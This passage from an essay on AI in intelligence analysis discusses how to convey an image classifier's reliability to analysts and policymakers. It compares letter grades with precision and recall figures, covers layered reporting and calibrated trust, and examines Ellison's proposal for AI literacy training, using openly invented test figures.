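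The researchers repeated the experiment with 175 members of the Canadian and American public, most of whom had never seen the scale. Their answers were much like the analysts', which suggests that professional experience does little to change how people interpret the grades. But neither group had real reports to judge and there were no right answers, so the experiment can test people's consistency but can't show whether the grades lead them to correct conclusions.

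### Which letter the classifier would get

Even if everyone agreed on what the letters meant, it would be hard to choose one for the classifier, because a model's record looks very different depending on which results the grader counts. The table uses the invented test results for version 4.2.

| What the grader counts | Share correct | Letter this suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Flags in the even test set | 95% | A or B |
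| All 1,010 buildings in the country | 95% | A or B |
| Flags in the country | 15% | D |
| Unflagged buildings in the country | 99.9% | A |

The D follows from the NATO definition, "wrong more often than right". The last figure is less impressive than it looks, because 99% of the buildings are innocent anyway. A grader could still use the same test results to defend either an A or a D, and a reader who saw only the letter would not know which results it was based on.

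Human sources have uneven records too. An engineer may be reliable on pumps but not on politics, and his handler will usually know this and can say so in the descriptor. A model's limits are harder to guess. In Shaya's tests on radar images, a network that identified vehicles almost perfectly in familiar surroundings was usually wrong in new ones, although its task had not changed.

An agency could give a model a separate letter for each task, such as a B for finding aircraft on runways and a D for finding weapons sites. That would answer much of the objection. But the agency would also have to specify the version, region, sensor and threshold that each letter applies to. Those details make up most of a performance statement, and giving the actual counts instead of the letter would take no more space.

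F (reliability cannot be judged) is the correct grade for a model that nobody has tested on the task. Participants in the British research by Hughes and colleagues asked how assessment staff could build credibility for models with no track record, such as one suited to a single, very specific context. However, confirmed biological weapons sites are so rare, and new model versions so frequent, that most classifiers for finding these sites might stay at F permanently. F would then be as uninformative as the many B2s, because nearly every model would get it.

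Readers may also take an F for a bad mark. Samet showed the captains half of a grade and asked them to estimate the other half. The 27 who thought that the two halves were related judged a source graded F more than twice as likely to come with a 5 (improbable information) as with a 1 (confirmed information), at 21% against 9%. An F gives no reason to expect either. Its position at the bottom of the column, below "unreliable", may have influenced the captains. "Not tested on buildings of this type" would be harder to misread than an F.

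If analysts write that the model flagged 9 of 10 known sites and 41 of 100 vaccine plants and similar buildings, one reader cannot take this to mean 40% and another 80%. A reader could still mistake "9 of 10" for the chance that a flag is right, so the report must also give that chance, known as the precision. With that addition, the performance statement is clearly better than a letter grade for a tested model and no worse for an untested one.

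Hughes and colleagues propose something closer to a letter grade. Analysts would reduce technical measures such as error rates, precision and recall to two ratings, one for the model's accuracy and one for its past consistency. They would then combine these into a single rating of "statistical confidence", which would help them choose the words for probability and confidence in the report. This would spare readers the arithmetic. But the same rating can't support both a judgment that the flagged building is a weapons site, which depends on the model's precision, and a judgment that the country has no other sites, which depends on its recall. If analysts do combine the measures, they should do it separately for each judgment.

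### How officials responded to AI intelligence

The officials in the simulated election-security crisis scrutinised intelligence from AI much more closely than other intelligence and wanted more assurance than usual before acting on it. They trusted AI more to identify events than to explain what caused them. A few asked how the model had been trained, how it had performed in tests and where people had used it before.

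Others could not have used the answers. One official said "I know so little about AI" and did not feel confident enough to make a decision. Participants with technical knowledge led the conversation, so the rest were left out of parts of it. Hughes and colleagues also mention evidence to the UK's Covid-19 Inquiry that Boris Johnson, as prime minister, had struggled to understand statistics and charts. A table of recall intervals would not help a reader with that difficulty, however carefully the agency had tested the model.

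They propose presenting the technical information in layers. Anyone should be able to understand the assessment itself, and readers could ask for details of the model's performance and limitations, perhaps in an annex. Officials could also attend a short, optional briefing from an expert before an important meeting. For the flagged building, the assessment might say that about 15 in 100 such flags would be correct if the country has 10 sites, and the annex would contain the test results.

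Layering is sensible, but much depends on what goes in the top layer, the assessment. An analyst might include the score of 0.91 there and leave the false flags for the annex because they seem technical. Anything that could change the reader's decision should go in the assessment, even if it is a number. In the Curveball case, the officials who most needed the warnings would not have known to ask for an annex.

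In interviews and focus groups, 30 analysts, assessment staff and other officials generally thought that in most cases a final report need only say that AI had been used, because the analyst would already have allowed for the model's error rates. One interviewee worried that detailed information about a tool might lead decision-makers to give it too much weight and ignore other sources. That is a real danger, but saying only that AI was used has problems too.

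The exercise can't establish what readers need. No comparison group saw the same intelligence without knowing it came from AI, and the officials knew researchers were watching them. Since the model's outputs were fictitious, nobody could check whether the extra scrutiny would have caught wrong outputs or only delayed action on right ones. In separate Norwegian research, senior military officers and analysts also liked the idea of varying the detail about uncertainty with the situation, though none had used such a system. Both groups described what they would like, which may not be what would improve their decisions.

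### Less trust or better judgment

A notice that a report used AI can make readers more cautious without making them better at recognising errors. In an invented example, a model produces 100 outputs, 60 right and 40 wrong. With no notice, readers accept 80% of both kinds. With a label reading "produced with AI", they accept 50% of both. With a good description of the model's strengths and weaknesses, they accept 70% of the right outputs and 20% of the wrong ones.

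| | Right outputs accepted | Wrong outputs accepted | Accepted outputs that are right | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No notice | 48 of 60 | 32 of 40 | 60% | 44 |
| "Produced with AI" | 30 of 60 | 20 of 40 | 60% | 50 |
| Good description | 42 of 60 | 8 of 40 | 84% | 26 |

The label and the description both reduce the number of accepted outputs from 80 to 50, so researchers who measured only average trust would find no difference between them. But the label increases the number of mistakes (wrong outputs accepted or right ones rejected), while the description reduces it by 18. To detect this difference, researchers have to show readers both right and wrong outputs and record the responses to each kind.

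If most of the outputs were wrong, as with the flags in the example country, the label would reduce mistakes, but rejecting every output would reduce them further, so this is a weak argument for labels. A label can be useful if it prompts readers to ask about the model, as ODNI's watermark and the NGA's "machine-generated GEOINT" label both can. But neither is enough on its own for readers to tell a correct flag from a wrong one.

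A similar difference has appeared in research on intelligence analysts. Calibration training teaches people to match their confidence to how often they are right. In one experiment, the researchers concluded that it had made analysts less confident without improving their ability to monitor their own accuracy. Lower confidence is an improvement for overconfident people, but it does not help them work out which judgments to reconsider.

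Hughes and colleagues recommend training for decision-makers partly to "build their trust" in assessments that use AI. Such training could also persuade officials to accept more wrong outputs along with the right ones. A better aim is calibrated trust, which means relying on a system more when it is more likely to be right. *Yes, No, Maybe So* (2025), a report from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, sets this aim for expert systems that support analysts' decisions and express how uncertain their outputs are. It remains unclear how analysts use that information. For an image classifier, a statement of uncertainty helps only if it is accurate, but the encoders that Lehmann and colleagues tested became more overconfident as the images got worse.

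### Ellison's case for training analysts

If policymakers can't be expected to interpret a model's test results, the analysts who write for them will have to. In *All-Source Intelligence Analysts as Confident Consumers of AI-Enabled Outputs*, Ellison (2026) argues that all analysts who combine different kinds of intelligence need AI literacy training. They would learn to commission models sensibly and evaluate the outputs, rather than to build or operate the models themselves.

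Ellison does not think analysts can leave this to specialists. Developers and operators may have a commercial or professional interest in making their tools seem impressive, and their training often focuses on technical practicalities. They may not ask whether a tool suits the question or whether its output has another explanation. Analysts are also likely to examine an output less carefully when it agrees with what they expected, which was part of the problem with Curveball.

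The training would equip analysts to ask three sets of questions:

- What kinds of question can the tool address, and do they include the one the decision-maker needs answered?
- What data did the developers train it on, and how similar are those data to the case at hand?
- What does the output represent (a description, an estimate, a classification or a causal relationship), and what are its limitations?

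For the flagged building, the first set would show that the classifier assesses how closely a building resembles known weapons sites, whereas the policymaker wants to know what goes on inside it. The third would stop an analyst from reading the score of 0.91 as a 91% chance. With the second, a trained analyst would know to ask about the training data and would understand why "NOT DISCLOSED" matters, but could not supply the facts the vendor withholds. Training helps analysts get the most from a good descriptor and can help them spot a bad one, but it cannot replace testing the model.

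Ellison would concentrate the training on outputs that people could not produce. When software only speeds up a task, such as counting trucks in photographs, analysts can check the results by doing part of the work by hand. They can't do this when a model finds a pattern that no person could find, so they need to understand what the model depends on. The classifier is in between, because an analyst can examine the same photograph but can't reproduce the score.

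Even good training has limits in weapons intelligence, because many questions concern something rare or unprecedented. Ellison accepts that a lack of comparable cases may limit what AI can contribute, and that analysts will still need their traditional skills. He also suggests that people who grew up with digital technology may trust AI too readily, so an agency can't assume younger recruits need less training.

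Ellison's essay has not been peer reviewed and does not report a test of any course. The experiments on source grades and calibration give some reason to want such a test. A flow diagram did not improve officers' ratings, analysts interpreted the grades much as the public did, and calibration training made analysts less confident without making them more discerning. None of these experiments tested the conceptual training Ellison proposes, so they don't show that it would fail.

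An agency could test this at modest cost by showing analysts a mixture of correct and incorrect flags for buildings whose purpose it already knows. Half of the analysts would have taken the course. Within each half, some would see only a label saying that AI produced the flag, some would see a letter grade, and the rest would see the model's test results. The agency would then count how many correct flags each group accepted and how many incorrect ones it rejected. There are few confirmed weapons sites but plenty of vaccine plants, so the trial would at least show which descriptions help analysts reject false alarms.
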